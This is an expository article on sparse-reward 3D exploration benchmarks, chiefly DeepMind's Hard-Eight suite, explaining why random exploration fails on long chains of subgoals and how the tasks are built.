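# Sparse-reward 3D exploration benchmarks: how tasks are built so that random exploration fails, and what they measure

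## What a sparse-reward 3D exploration task is

A sparse-reward 3D exploration task tests a learning program in a simulated three-dimensional world where the only reward comes after a long series of correct actions. Researchers collect such tasks into suites and use them as benchmarks, mainly to compare ways of exploring, which means trying behaviour the program has not tried before. The best-documented suite is Hard-Eight, a set of eight tasks that Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019).

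One of the eight tasks is Baseball. The program controls a figure in a small room with a ball high on a plinth and a sensor that opens a door. The figure must find a stick, pick it up, knock the ball off the plinth, pick up the ball and touch it to the sensor. The door then opens onto a second room containing a large apple. Collecting the apple earns the only reward and ends the attempt. A figure that opens the door but never collects the apple scores the same as one that does nothing.

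### Learning by trial and error

Baseball is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from the consequences of its actions. The program is the agent, and the world around it is the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to update an internal state, from which it picks its next action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from its internal state. An episode is one run through the task, from a starting position to an end point.

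In Baseball, the agent observes a 96 by 72 pixel colour image from the figure's viewpoint, plus a few readings such as whether the hand holds an object. It has 46 actions for moving, turning, gripping and rotating whatever the figure holds. Each action lasts two frames, or ticks of the simulation. Gulcehre and colleagues recorded three people playing the task with these same actions. The players' episodes lasted 492 frames on average, or roughly 246 decisions.

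After every action the environment also returns a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. In Baseball the reward is zero until the agent gets the apple. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reward to guide it, so most methods also rely on value, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as measuring performance over the long run rather than now. A value estimate is the agent's prediction of how much more reward it will receive from a given situation if it keeps following its policy.

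Future rewards are multiplied by a discount factor γ, set between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so they count for less than present ones. The Hard-Eight experiments used 0.997, which makes a reward of 1 that lies 246 decisions away worth about 0.48 at the start of the episode. With a γ of 0.99, it would be worth only about 0.08. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines how much a distant apple can be worth to the agent, before any learning takes place.

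How does the agent arrive at its estimates? One common method is Q-learning, on which DeepMind built DQN, the agent that first reached human level on a large share of Atari video games. The agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s. Suppose it takes that action, receives reward r and lands in situation s′. It then works out

r + γ · max q(s′, a′),

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards that figure. After the first apple, the action that collected the apple gains value. On later updates the action before it gains some too, because it leads to a situation that now has value. In this way the estimates spread backwards towards the start of the episode.

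Before it reaches the first apple, the agent learns nothing from the same rule. If every estimate starts at zero, the reward, the old estimate and the best next estimate are all zero, so the update changes nothing. A neural network starts from small random estimates instead, but without any reward, training only pulls them towards zero. Either way, the agent has no reason to prefer the stick to the wall. Gulcehre and colleagues write that an ordinary agent has to solve the task by accident before it can begin to learn how to solve it.

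### Sparse reward, random exploration and credit

A reward is sparse when it is zero at almost every step and appears only after a long sequence of correct actions. The size of the reward doesn't affect its sparsity. Baseball would be just as sparse if the apple gave a thousand times as much reward, but much less sparse if picking up the stick gave a small one. Getting the stick, getting the ball and opening the door are subgoals, which the agent must complete before it can reach the reward.

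Whether the agent ever finds the reward by chance depends on how it explores. The simplest approach is random exploration, which adds unguided randomness to the agent's actions. Its usual form is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value estimate. In the Hard-Eight experiments, 256 copies of an agent gathered experience in parallel, each with its own ε, ranging from 0.4 to below 0.001.

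Given unlimited time, an agent that acts at random would try everything, but in practice it makes little progress. In a room with a ball and a stick, it is as likely to step back as forward, and if it happens to grip the stick, it will probably let go a moment later. The time it needs grows exponentially with the length of the required sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* makes this point about an Atari game, and it applies equally to the room. Some agents instead give themselves a novelty reward, a bonus for encountering something new or hard to predict.

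An agent that reaches the reward once may also fail to learn from it. The successful episode contains hundreds of actions, most of which had nothing to do with the result, and the agent has to work out which ones mattered, a problem called credit assignment. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) show learning curves in which DQN occasionally finds a reward in the game Montezuma's Revenge but never learns to get it consistently. They attribute this to the very large number of samples the network needs, which a rare reward cannot provide. An agent with a score near zero may therefore have explored badly, or it may have found the reward and failed to learn from it.

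### What the agent cannot see, and what changes

In Baseball, the agent sees only what is in front of it, so a stick behind it does not appear in the image. Seeing only part of the world at any moment is called partial observability, and it means the agent may have to remember what it saw earlier.

The T-Maze is the simplest form of the problem. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) recommends it as a sanity check for memory. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a cue that shows whether the reward is up or down at the far end. The cue then disappears. Both directions look the same at the junction, so only an agent that remembers the cue can choose better than chance. Lengthening the corridor makes the test harder without changing anything else.

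Agents usually get their memory from a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a set of numbers from each step to the next and combines them with the new observation. Those numbers are the internal state in Murphy's loop. A recurrent network makes memory possible but does not guarantee it, because the network has to learn what to keep. In a sparse-reward task, it learns this from the same reward that the agent rarely sees, so an agent that fails to explore may also fail to learn what to remember.

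Baseball also changes from one episode to the next. A program places the plinth and the stick, picks the colours and materials of walls and objects, and starts the figure in a new spot, facing a new direction. Building worlds by program is called procedural generation. A sequence of key presses that worked once will very probably fail on the next attempt, because the stick is somewhere else.

### Atari games and the trouble with determinism

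Earlier work on hard exploration had no such variation. Its standard tests were Atari 2600 games from the late 1970s and 1980s, which researchers run through the Arcade Learning Environment. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of two games that became notorious, the player explores an underground pyramid of 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the first reward: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a golden key. DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration trained on the game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play, and scored zero.

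Pitfall! is worse in one respect, because random play loses points more often than it gains them. Many simple agents therefore learn to stand still. *Go-Explore* (2019) lists Pitfall! scores for seventeen earlier algorithms, and none is above zero.

These games are hard, but an agent can score well on them by memorising a good sequence of actions, without learning to respond to the screen. The Atari console had no source of randomness, so every game starts in the same state, and the same joystick movements always produce the same result.

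Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately crude algorithm named the Brute. It stores every history of play it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. Because nothing in the game varies, it learns the exact value of a history from a single trial. The Brute did badly in some games (1.1 points in Freeway, against 32.2 for DQN), but in Asterix it averaged 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501. In an earlier evaluation under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

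The next test added "sticky actions", which give the game a 25% chance at each time step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's scores changed much less, from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. This is good evidence that the old scores didn't distinguish the ability to play a game from the ability to repeat a fixed sequence of actions.

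None of the five games in that experiment was a famous exploration problem, but the same objection was soon raised about results on Montezuma's Revenge. The Go-Explore algorithm stores the states it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Its reported scores on the game were 43,763 in one configuration and 666,474 in another, while DQN had scored zero. Irpan (2018), in *go explore*, objected that the search needed either a fully deterministic game or a simulator that could jump to any chosen state, and that the later stage, which turns the discovered route into a more robust policy, needed such jumps too. *First return, then explore* (2020), by the algorithm's developers, partly concedes the point by acknowledging that a memorised sequence can earn high scores in Atari games, and it reports tests of the finished policies with sticky actions.

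Imitation drew the same criticism. *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, by Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, trained an agent to copy human play from a single video, and the agent beat human-level scores on both games. According to Gulcehre and colleagues, Arthur Juliani argued in 2018 that work of this kind, including Go-Explore, relied on the environment being deterministic. Randomness can also cause novelty-driven agents to fail. In *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), BYOL-Explore, a strong agent of this type, stopped discovering new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge almost at once when it had only its novelty reward and sticky actions were switched on. A version redesigned to handle randomness still found most of the rooms.

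Sticky actions are no longer much of a barrier. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports average scores of 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall! with sticky actions always on. The method still needs a simulator that can return to saved states during training, although the finished policy plays without one. But sticky actions only disturb the agent's progress along a route, and the route and the key's position are the same in every episode.

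*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark from New York University and the games-software company Unity, is a 3D building of up to 100 floors. A program generates its layout, lighting and textures. Juliani and colleagues recommended testing agents on towers absent from training. They expected both the Brute and Go-Explore to do poorly on those towers, but did not test either. The camera in Obstacle Tower follows the agent's character from behind. Hard-Eight, published later the same year, uses a first-person view, so an agent has to cope with both a changing room and a narrow view of it.

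### Which ability the score reflects

That combination deliberately makes memorising a route nearly useless, but it also makes a score harder to interpret. In *JAXenstein*, Tao and Konidaris (2026) ran an agent with a recurrent network on a set of first-person mazes, using different exploration methods, two of them with novelty rewards. All did poorly in a small maze whose goal never moves. Tao and Konidaris conclude that the field needs better memory mechanisms and better exploration, but their result doesn't show which of the two was missing.

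An agent can also succeed at a task without the ability it is meant to test. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that agents in first-person benchmarks often rely on perceptual shortcuts, which are cues in the current image that let them succeed without remembering. One safeguard, used for the suite that includes the T-Maze, is to admit a task to a memory benchmark only if agents do better on it with memory. This checks whether memory helps, but not whether the task tests any other ability.

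Baseball requires many abilities besides exploration. The agent has to steer, handle a stick with some precision, recognise a ball in an unfamiliar colour and trace a single reward back through hundreds of decisions. It is therefore hard to tell which ability an agent's success or failure reflects. Human scores are also an imperfect baseline, because the keyboard and mouse controls made it awkward for people to rotate the stick.

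## Why random actions almost never complete a chain of subgoals

Gulcehre and colleagues count seven steps in Baseball, from finding the stick to walking through the door and collecting the apple. An agent that acts at random might occasionally complete any one of them, but it earns the reward only if it completes all seven in order within one episode.

### Multiplying the probabilities

Let p₁ be the probability that the agent completes the first subgoal during an episode, p₂ the probability that it completes the second given that it has completed the first, and so on, counting the apple as the last subgoal. The probability that the episode succeeds is

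P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each p is conditional on the earlier subgoals, so the formula does not assume that the subgoals are independent. For instance, an agent that finds the stick late has less time left to deal with the ball, and the later p values reflect this.

Suppose random actions complete each of the seven subgoals with the same probability p. Gulcehre and colleagues trained their agents for at least 10 billion steps per task. If an episode lasts 500 steps, about twice as many decisions as the human players needed, that is at least 20 million episodes.

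| Probability per subgoal | Average number of episodes per success | Expected successes in 20 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.28 billion | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 10 million | 2 |
| 0.2 | 78,125 | 256 |

If p is 0.05, we would expect one success in 64 runs of this size. Doubling p multiplies the expected number of successes by 2⁷, or 128, and raising it by just 10% nearly doubles them. A slightly smaller room or a stick that is easier to grip could therefore make a hopeless task feasible. The formula is also poor for forecasting, because any error in estimating p is magnified in the same way.

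One very hard subgoal can reduce the chance of completing a chain as much as several fairly hard ones. If seven subgoals each have a probability of 0.2, the expected number of successes in 20 million attempts is 256. If the seventh has a probability of 0.001 instead, the expected number falls to about 1.3.

Procedural generation can make a lucky first success more likely by making p vary between episodes. Suppose p is 0.05 in half of the episodes and 0.15 in the other half, perhaps because the stick sometimes lies near the starting point. The average is still 0.1, but the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 17, nearly all of them in the easier half.

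### How milestone rewards change the sum

Now suppose the environment pays a milestone reward for every subgoal, and the agent masters each subgoal as soon as it has been paid for it once. It needs 1/p₁ episodes on average to complete the first subgoal. From then on it completes that one every time, so it needs another 1/p₂ episodes for the second. The total is

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ.

At p = 0.05 this comes to 140 episodes, against 1.28 billion without milestones. In steps, it is 70,000 against 640 billion.

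It is generous to assume that an agent masters a subgoal after one reward, since DQN found rewards in Montezuma's Revenge without learning to repeat them. But even an agent that needed a thousand successes at each subgoal would take 140,000 episodes, about 9,000 times fewer than an agent without milestones needs for its first success.

Formal results on simpler problems show the same gap. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain of states in which the agent starts with 20 states on either side. An agent that receives only the final reward needs more than a million units of experience on average. A bonus for exploring cuts this to 840, and adding a shaping reward, which scores intermediate progress, cuts it to 42 at most. Whitehead (1991) considered an outside critic who watches the agent and tells it whether its last action was good. The search time then grows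 at most in proportion to the number of states, even if the critic rarely comments.

A curriculum, which starts the agent on easier versions of the task, can also make the reward less sparse. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, studied an agent that must choose a number close to a target. In their sparse version, the reward is almost zero outside a narrow band around the target. By their formula, an agent that starts six band-widths away instead of four takes nearly 9,000 times as long to learn. When the reward rises steadily as the agent nears the target, the same change adds only about a tenth to the learning time. They also found that an agent penalised for effort may learn to do nothing, much as simple agents learn to stand still in Pitfall!.

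A benchmark designer might leave out rewards for milestones because they give away part of what the agent is supposed to discover. In Baseball, for example, a reward for picking up the stick would reveal that the stick matters. Gulcehre and colleagues add that such hints are hard to specify, and that agents often learn to exploit the modified reward in unexpected ways.

### Why counting action sequences overstates the difficulty

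Counting action sequences makes the task look far harder. Humans average 246 decisions in Baseball, and with 46 actions available at each one, there are 46²⁴⁶ possible sequences, a number with 410 digits. If only one of them led to the apple, an agent acting at random would almost certainly never find it.

Many different action sequences reach the apple. The agent can approach the stick from any side, turn left and back again, or bump into a wall on the way. The subgoal probabilities account for all these variations, which is why even the pessimistic value of 0.05 per subgoal gives odds as high as one in 1.28 billion.

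*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows that the number of possible action sequences can greatly overstate how long an agent takes to learn a task. If only one sequence earns a reward, an agent may have to try nearly all of them. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions to choose from at each step, that worst case is about 10²⁵ steps. Two standard agents, DQN and PPO, each learned to play those 50 steps perfectly in under 1.5 million steps.

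Random movement does waste a lot of time, however. If a figure takes each step in a new random direction, its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so getting twice as far takes four times as long. After 500 steps it is typically about as far away as 22 steps in a straight line would have taken it. In Baseball, many of the 46 actions don't move the figure at all. In Push Blocks, another Hard-Eight task, Gulcehre and colleagues plotted the paths of an agent trained without demonstrations for 5 billion steps, and it still moved around the room much like a random walker.

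Slow movement lowers every p, but that alone does not make a task hopeless. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, show that if every move has an equally likely reverse, the time a random walk needs to visit every state grows only polynomially with the number of states (for example, as its square or cube). Most simple grid mazes meet this condition.

Random exploration takes much longer when a mistake erases earlier progress. Liu and Brunskill's counterexample is a chain of n steps in which one action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to choose correctly n times in a row. They compare this to Montezuma's Revenge, where a death sends the player back.

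A mistake that the agent cannot undo is worse still, because extra time no longer helps. Suppose each attempt at a subgoal has a 1% chance of success. An agent that can keep trying will succeed within 500 attempts 99% of the time. If each attempt also has a 3% chance of making the subgoal impossible, the agent will succeed at most 25% of the time, however long the episode lasts. Some of the Hard-Eight tasks allow mistakes of this kind.

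### What a run without any reward can establish

Suppose an agent has probability P of earning a reward in each episode. The probability that it fails in all of N independent episodes is (1 − P)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives P ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an agent fails in all N episodes, one can say with 95% confidence that P is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

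For 20 million failed episodes, the upper limit on the product of the seven subgoal probabilities is 0.00000015. The seventh root of that limit is about 0.106, so the agent could have completed each subgoal roughly one time in ten, given the ones before, and still have earned nothing in 10 billion steps.

The rule holds only roughly for training runs, because their episodes are not independent. In the Hard-Eight experiments, the 256 copies of the agent were periodically updated from the same network. If that network came to favour walking into a corner, most of the copies would do so together, and thousands of failed episodes would provide little more information than one.

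The agent's chance of success also changes as it learns. That alone would be a smaller problem, because the limit would then apply to the average chance over the run. Separate runs with different starting networks are much closer to independent, but Gulcehre and colleagues had only five per task. Five failures out of five are compatible with a chance as high as 45% that a run finds the reward.

### Random search and combination locks

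Theorists had worked out how much time random search takes well before anyone built Hard-Eight. Whitehead analysed a Q-learning agent whose value estimates all start at zero and whose only reward comes at the goal. The agent moves at random until it first reaches the goal, and its search time depends on whether a random move is more likely to take it towards the goal or away from it.

Suppose an agent moves at random, starting 10 moves from the goal, and can stray up to 100 moves away. If each move is equally likely to lead toward the goal or away from it, the agent needs about 1,900 moves on average to reach the goal. If 51% of moves lead away, it needs about 22,500, and at 55%, about 25 billion. Whitehead expected that in real tasks, random actions would lead away from the goal more often than toward it. For example, a robot that fits engine parts together at random will more often do something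 useless or harmful than something helpful.

However, Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in the reward or the starting estimates removes the exponential search time. One version subtracts 1 point for every action. Actions the agent has tried then look worse than those it hasn't, so choosing the best-looking action leads it to try new ones.

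In *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), the same two researchers found that this agent needs on the order of n³ moves in the worst case in a world of n states. They also proved that any method that starts without knowing what its actions do needs at least that order of moves in some worlds. In one world of 100 states, any such method may need as many as 166,650 moves. Their proof assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

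The combination lock is the standard example of a problem that defeats random exploration. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the agent makes H choices in a row and gets a reward only if every choice is correct. An agent that doesn't adapt its exploration has to guess the whole combination at once, which takes on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, or about a billion for 30 choices.

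In Baseball, unlike with a combination lock, the agent can fumble and try again, but the odds are calculated the same way. At p = 0.05 for each subgoal, completing all seven is as likely as guessing, in one try, the combination of a lock with seven dials and 20 positions on each.

Researchers have since made the locks harder. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a lock with only four states, in which any wrong action sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode, so even a small world can be hard to explore. The lock in *PC-PG* (2020) also misleads the agent by giving a small penalty for each correct step and none for a wrong one. It has two long chains, and the agent can't tell at the start which one ends in the better reward. An agent with a novelty reward reached the end of one chain but succeeded only about half the time, because it often failed to go back and explore the other.

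Deep Sea, a test by Ian Osband and colleagues, turns the lock into a grid. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) describes an agent that starts at the top left and moves down one row at a time, going either left or right. The reward is at the bottom right, so the agent has to go right every time, and each extra row halves the chance that it does so at random. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so an agent that learns from its early episodes will come to avoid the only route to the reward and do worse than one that keeps choosing at random.

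Osband (2017) argues in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* that such problems call for deep exploration, in which the agent accepts a series of losses to get information that arrives only several steps later. The proposed method randomly draws one set of value estimates that fits the agent's experience so far, and the agent acts on it. The draws differ widely where the agent knows little, so some will send it all the way to the right. Gulcehre and colleagues added a later form of this idea to one of their agents, but that agent still earned no reward on any Hard-Eight task.

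### Guarantees for directed exploration

Novelty rewards and deep exploration are forms of directed exploration, in which the agent uses what it has learned to decide what to try next. Some directed methods come with a guarantee. The best known is E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). E3 records which states it has visited often enough to predict what each action does there. If it can get a nearly optimal reward while staying within those states, it does so. Otherwise it plans a route to states it knows less well.

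*Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes a lock where every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. With A actions and S states, an epsilon-greedy agent can need on the order of A^S explorations. The paper contrasts this with the E3 algorithm, for which Kearns and Singh proved that the number of actions needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of time over which rewards matter.

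R-MAX, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, achieves a similar guarantee more simply. It assumes that any action the agent has not tried often enough gives the largest possible reward, so an agent that plans for reward seeks out those actions. It corrects the assumption once the agent has tried the action enough times. Laidlaw and colleagues report that R-MAX needs at most S × A × T steps in a world without randomness, where T is the length of an episode.

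This bound is little help in a 3D world such as the one in Baseball. Suppose we divide the room coarsely into 100 squares and count 36 compass directions. The figure then has 3,600 combinations of position and direction, the stick has another 3,600, and the ball can be on any of 100 squares. That makes 1.3 billion states, without counting heights, colours, shapes or whether the figure is holding anything. With 46 actions and 500 steps, the bound comes to about 30 trillion steps, 3,000 times the length of the training run.

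Treating each image as a state would be far worse, since the agent would almost never see exactly the same image twice. Kearns and Singh acknowledged that their proof requires the agent to observe the true state of the world, which a first-person view does not show, and that it does not cover worlds too large to handle state by state.

*DISCOVER* (2025) avoids the dependence on size in a different setting. Its agent chooses practice goals in the direction of the final target, using its own learned estimates to judge that direction. The time until the target comes within reach then depends on how far away it was at the start, not on the number of other goals in the world. However, the method needs a target from the start, whereas the Baseball agent has to discover that there is an apple behind the door.

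### When random exploration is enough

Most widely used agents explore at random, and many of them succeed anyway. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a measure called the effective horizon. They define it through a simple planning method. At each step, the method tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, continues each one with random play, and repeats this m times. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. With A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

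H = k + log_A(m),

using whichever k and m find the best policy at the lowest cost. The total number of steps is T² × Aᴴ, so H takes the place that the full episode length T has in the worst case.

If only one sequence of actions is rewarded, H is about as large as T, and random exploration almost never finds that sequence. If every correct action is rewarded, H is close to 1. It stays close to 1 even if the agent receives all the reward at the end of the episode, because random play after a good first action still gets slightly more reward on average than after a bad one. In the Freeway example, H is at most 10.2, compared with an episode length of 50.

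Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon by mapping every state of 155 deterministic game and maze environments. In 104 of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the best average result when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of those 104 within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. Where PPO succeeded, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps it needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.26 for the R-MAX bound.

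In the seven-subgoal example with p = 0.05, random play succeeds once in 1.28 billion episodes. This implies an effective horizon H of at least 5.5, since 46 to the power of 5.5 is roughly that number. That horizon is very short compared with the 500 decisions in an episode, but 1.28 billion episodes is still far beyond the training budget. The effective horizon is only a rough guide to Baseball, because it applies to worlds without randomness and leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one situation what worked in a similar one.

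Recent theory also distinguishes a late reward from an all-or-nothing one. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared agents that see a reward after each step with agents that see only the total at the end. They describe a method that learns efficiently from the total alone, provided that one fixed collection of experience could cover whatever any policy might encounter. Without further conditions on the reward, however, they construct a two-step problem in which learning from the total takes exponentially more episodes than learning from each step. Baseball's reward is both late and all-or-nothing, since the total is zero for every episode in which the agent fails to reach the apple.

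Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, study an agent that chooses a series of movements and earns a high reward only if it ends up close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions but doesn't grow with the number of movements. This fits the product formula, because a later movement can cancel a bad one, so extra movements add no new conditions for success. Each extra dimension does add one, because the agent must also be in the right place along that dimension. Likewise, the exponent in Baseball is the number of subgoals, which is seven, and not the number of decisions, which is in the hundreds.

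Vastola and Rajan also found that when the situation varies widely from one episode to the next, learning time can grow polynomially instead of exponentially, because the agent's movements temporarily spread out and hit the target more often. But their equations describe the average over a very large number of episodes, so even a tiny chance of success always gives the modeled agent some signal, while a real agent gets none until its first success.

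## How the eight Hard-Eight tasks are built

Every Hard-Eight task contains a large apple that the figure cannot reach at the start, often because it is behind a closed door. All eight tasks use the same body and controls, but they differ in what the figure has to do to reach the apple and in how serious a mistake is.

### The simulated world and the body

DeepMind's Worlds Team built the tasks in Unity, a commercial video game engine. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) explains why DeepMind adopted it. An earlier platform, DeepMind Lab, ran on the engine of the shooting game Quake III. It worked well for navigation, but its primitive physics would have made it a poor base for tasks that involve stacking blocks or throwing keys.

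On the Unity platform, a scene contains the objects and their starting arrangement. A separate set of rules starts each episode, calculates the reward after every step and determines when the episode ends. The designers can therefore use the same agent body in many rooms, as they did in Hard-Eight.

Ward and colleagues also fixed the platform's interval between frames, at 33 milliseconds by default, so that a slow computer does not change how a thrown key flies. An ordinary Unity game lengthens this interval when a scene becomes too complex to simulate at full speed, which makes the simulation less accurate. At the default interval, the average human attempt at Baseball lasts about 16 seconds.

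The agent sees a small image of 6,912 pixels. It also receives the body's acceleration, the force the hand applies, whether the hand holds anything, and how far a held object is from the figure's face. It gets no map, coordinates or list of the objects in the room. In their experiments, Gulcehre and colleagues also gave the agent's network its own previous action and reward.

The avatar's hand is invisible and points wherever the avatar looks, so the avatar has to look up to lift a stick towards the top of a plinth. Other actions, out of 46 in total, move the hand nearer or farther away.

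| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
| Move in one of four directions or turn the view in one of four, at coarse or fine speed, without gripping | 16 |
| The same movements while gripping | 16 |
| Move the hand nearer or farther | 2 |
| Rotate a held object, either way around each of three axes | 6 |
| Move a held object nearer or farther, at coarse or fine speed | 4 |
| Grip without moving | 1 |
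| Do nothing | 1 |

The agent's hand stays closed only while the agent keeps choosing gripping actions, so carrying a key across a room requires one at every decision. Random exploration is very unlikely to do this. If the ten actions for a held object also keep the grip, then 27 of the 46 actions hold on to the key and the other 19 drop it. An agent choosing uniformly at random would hold on for 20 decisions in a row, or just over a second, about once in 42,000 attempts.

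An epsilon-greedy agent may do better by luck. If its untrained network gives the highest value to walking forward with a closed hand, the agent will carry whatever it picks up, but it will also keep walking into the first wall it meets.

The 46 actions simplify finer controls. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) describes the suite as continuous control, and its novelty-driven agent, also called BYOL-Explore, chose some actions from a list and set others as numbers on a scale. The agent also received a written instruction for the current task, which is not in the original list of observations. A random choice on a scale produces different movements from a random choice among 46 options, so the chance of completing a subgoal by accident depends on the controls as well as the room.

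### Why each action lasts two frames

The number of decisions in a carry also depends on the action repeat, the number of frames for which the simulation holds each action. Gulcehre and colleagues used an action repeat of 2, whereas 4 is common in Atari research.

A higher action repeat makes learning easier because the agent makes fewer decisions in the same amount of time. With an action repeat of 4, the carry in the example above would take 10 decisions instead of 20, and a random agent would succeed about once in 200 attempts. With an action repeat of 1, it would take 40 decisions, and the odds would be one in 1.8 billion.

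With a higher action repeat, the apple also loses less value to discounting. In Remember Sensor, the longest task, the average human attempt takes about 427 decisions at an action repeat of 2. With the discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.28 at the start. At an action repeat of 4, the same number of frames would take half as many decisions, and the reward would be worth 0.53.

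Gulcehre and colleagues settled on an action repeat of 2 as a compromise, after finding that 4 made the tasks too hard for the three human demonstrators. With a repeat of 4, each chosen action lasts 133 milliseconds at the platform's default speed, which is too long for smooth and intuitive movement. The demonstrators had to play with the agent's exact actions because the agents could not have learned from their recordings otherwise.

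The choice made the tasks harder for every agent, including those that never saw a demonstration. In a later attempt at Remember Sensor, Gulcehre and colleagues went back to 4 to shorten the episodes.

### One large apple

Collecting the large apple ends the episode. It appears to be worth 10 points, since people collected it in 54% of their recorded attempts at Throw Across and averaged 5.4 points. The large apple is the only source of positive reward in every task except Drawbridge, which also has small apples.

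When a task gives only one reward, at the end, neither the agent nor the researcher can tell from the reward how far the agent got before failing. To measure the failing agents' progress in Baseball, Gulcehre and colleagues had to define milestones by hand and count how often each agent reached them.

All eight tasks randomise where the agent starts and which way it faces. The table lists what else varies in each task and the average length of the human recordings.

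| Task | Average human attempt, in decisions | What else changes between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Sensor | 140 | Positions of the key and the sensor |
| Throw Across | 232 | Positions of the two keys; colours and materials, including those of the sensors |
| Baseball | 246 | Positions of the stick and the plinth; colours and materials |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 261 | Positions of the two keys and the sensor; colours and materials |
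| Navigate Cubes | 319 | Colours and materials |
| Drawbridge | 321 | Positions of the small apples; colours and materials |
| Push Blocks | 342 | Positions of the objects; the colour that the sensor requires; other colours and materials |
| Remember Sensor | 427 | The colour that the sensor requires; number, positions, shapes and materials of the blocks |

These averages include failed attempts, and length is a poor guide to difficulty. Attempts at Throw Across were the second shortest on average, yet people failed almost half of them.

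### Keys, sensors and doors

Wall Sensor is the simplest of the tasks. The figure starts in a small room with a key object and a sensor on the wall. It has to find the key, pick it up, carry it to the sensor and touch the two together. A door then opens, and the figure walks through and collects the apple.

The apple is behind a closed door, which the figure can only open by carrying a key to the sensor. A figure moving at random is unlikely to do this, so it will rarely reach the apple. If the room were open, it would sometimes bump into the apple.

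Baseball adds a step to getting the key, which is a ball on a plinth. The agent needs a stick to get the ball down.

In Wall Sensor Stack, the door stays open only while a key touches the sensor. The agent can open the door by holding a key against the sensor, but it cannot walk through while doing so. It has to find two keys and stack them carefully so that one still touches the sensor after the agent lets go, then walk through the door to the apple.

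Throw Across takes place in a U-shaped room with empty space between the two arms. Two keys lie near the starting point. The figure must throw one key across the gap, then carry the other around the bottom of the U. It needs both keys to open the two locked doors in front of the apple. Throwing is the step that least resembles anything in the other tasks. The figure has to face the gap, swing or push the key and release it at the right moment, and the reward doesn't indicate whether a failed throw was close.

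In these tasks, the simulated physics determines the order of the steps. The reward depends only on the apple, not on whether the agent used the stick or stacked the keys. The agent is therefore free to find its own way to do each step, but a bug in the simulation can also let it skip one. In the first version of Wall Sensor Stack, for example, a bug let an agent keep the door open without stacking anything.

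### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

In Push Blocks, the figure starts in a medium-sized room with a sensor set into a recess in the floor and several objects that it can push but not lift. It has to see which colour the sensor requires, find a block of that colour, push it into the recess, go through the door that opens and collect the apple. A figure that drops the key in Wall Sensor can pick it up again, but one that pushes the wrong object into the recess here can no longer complete the task in that episode.

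This rules out trying one block after another. Suppose there are four blocks and one has the right colour. An agent that has learned to push blocks into the recess but ignores colour will succeed in a quarter of its episodes, and more time will not raise that rate.

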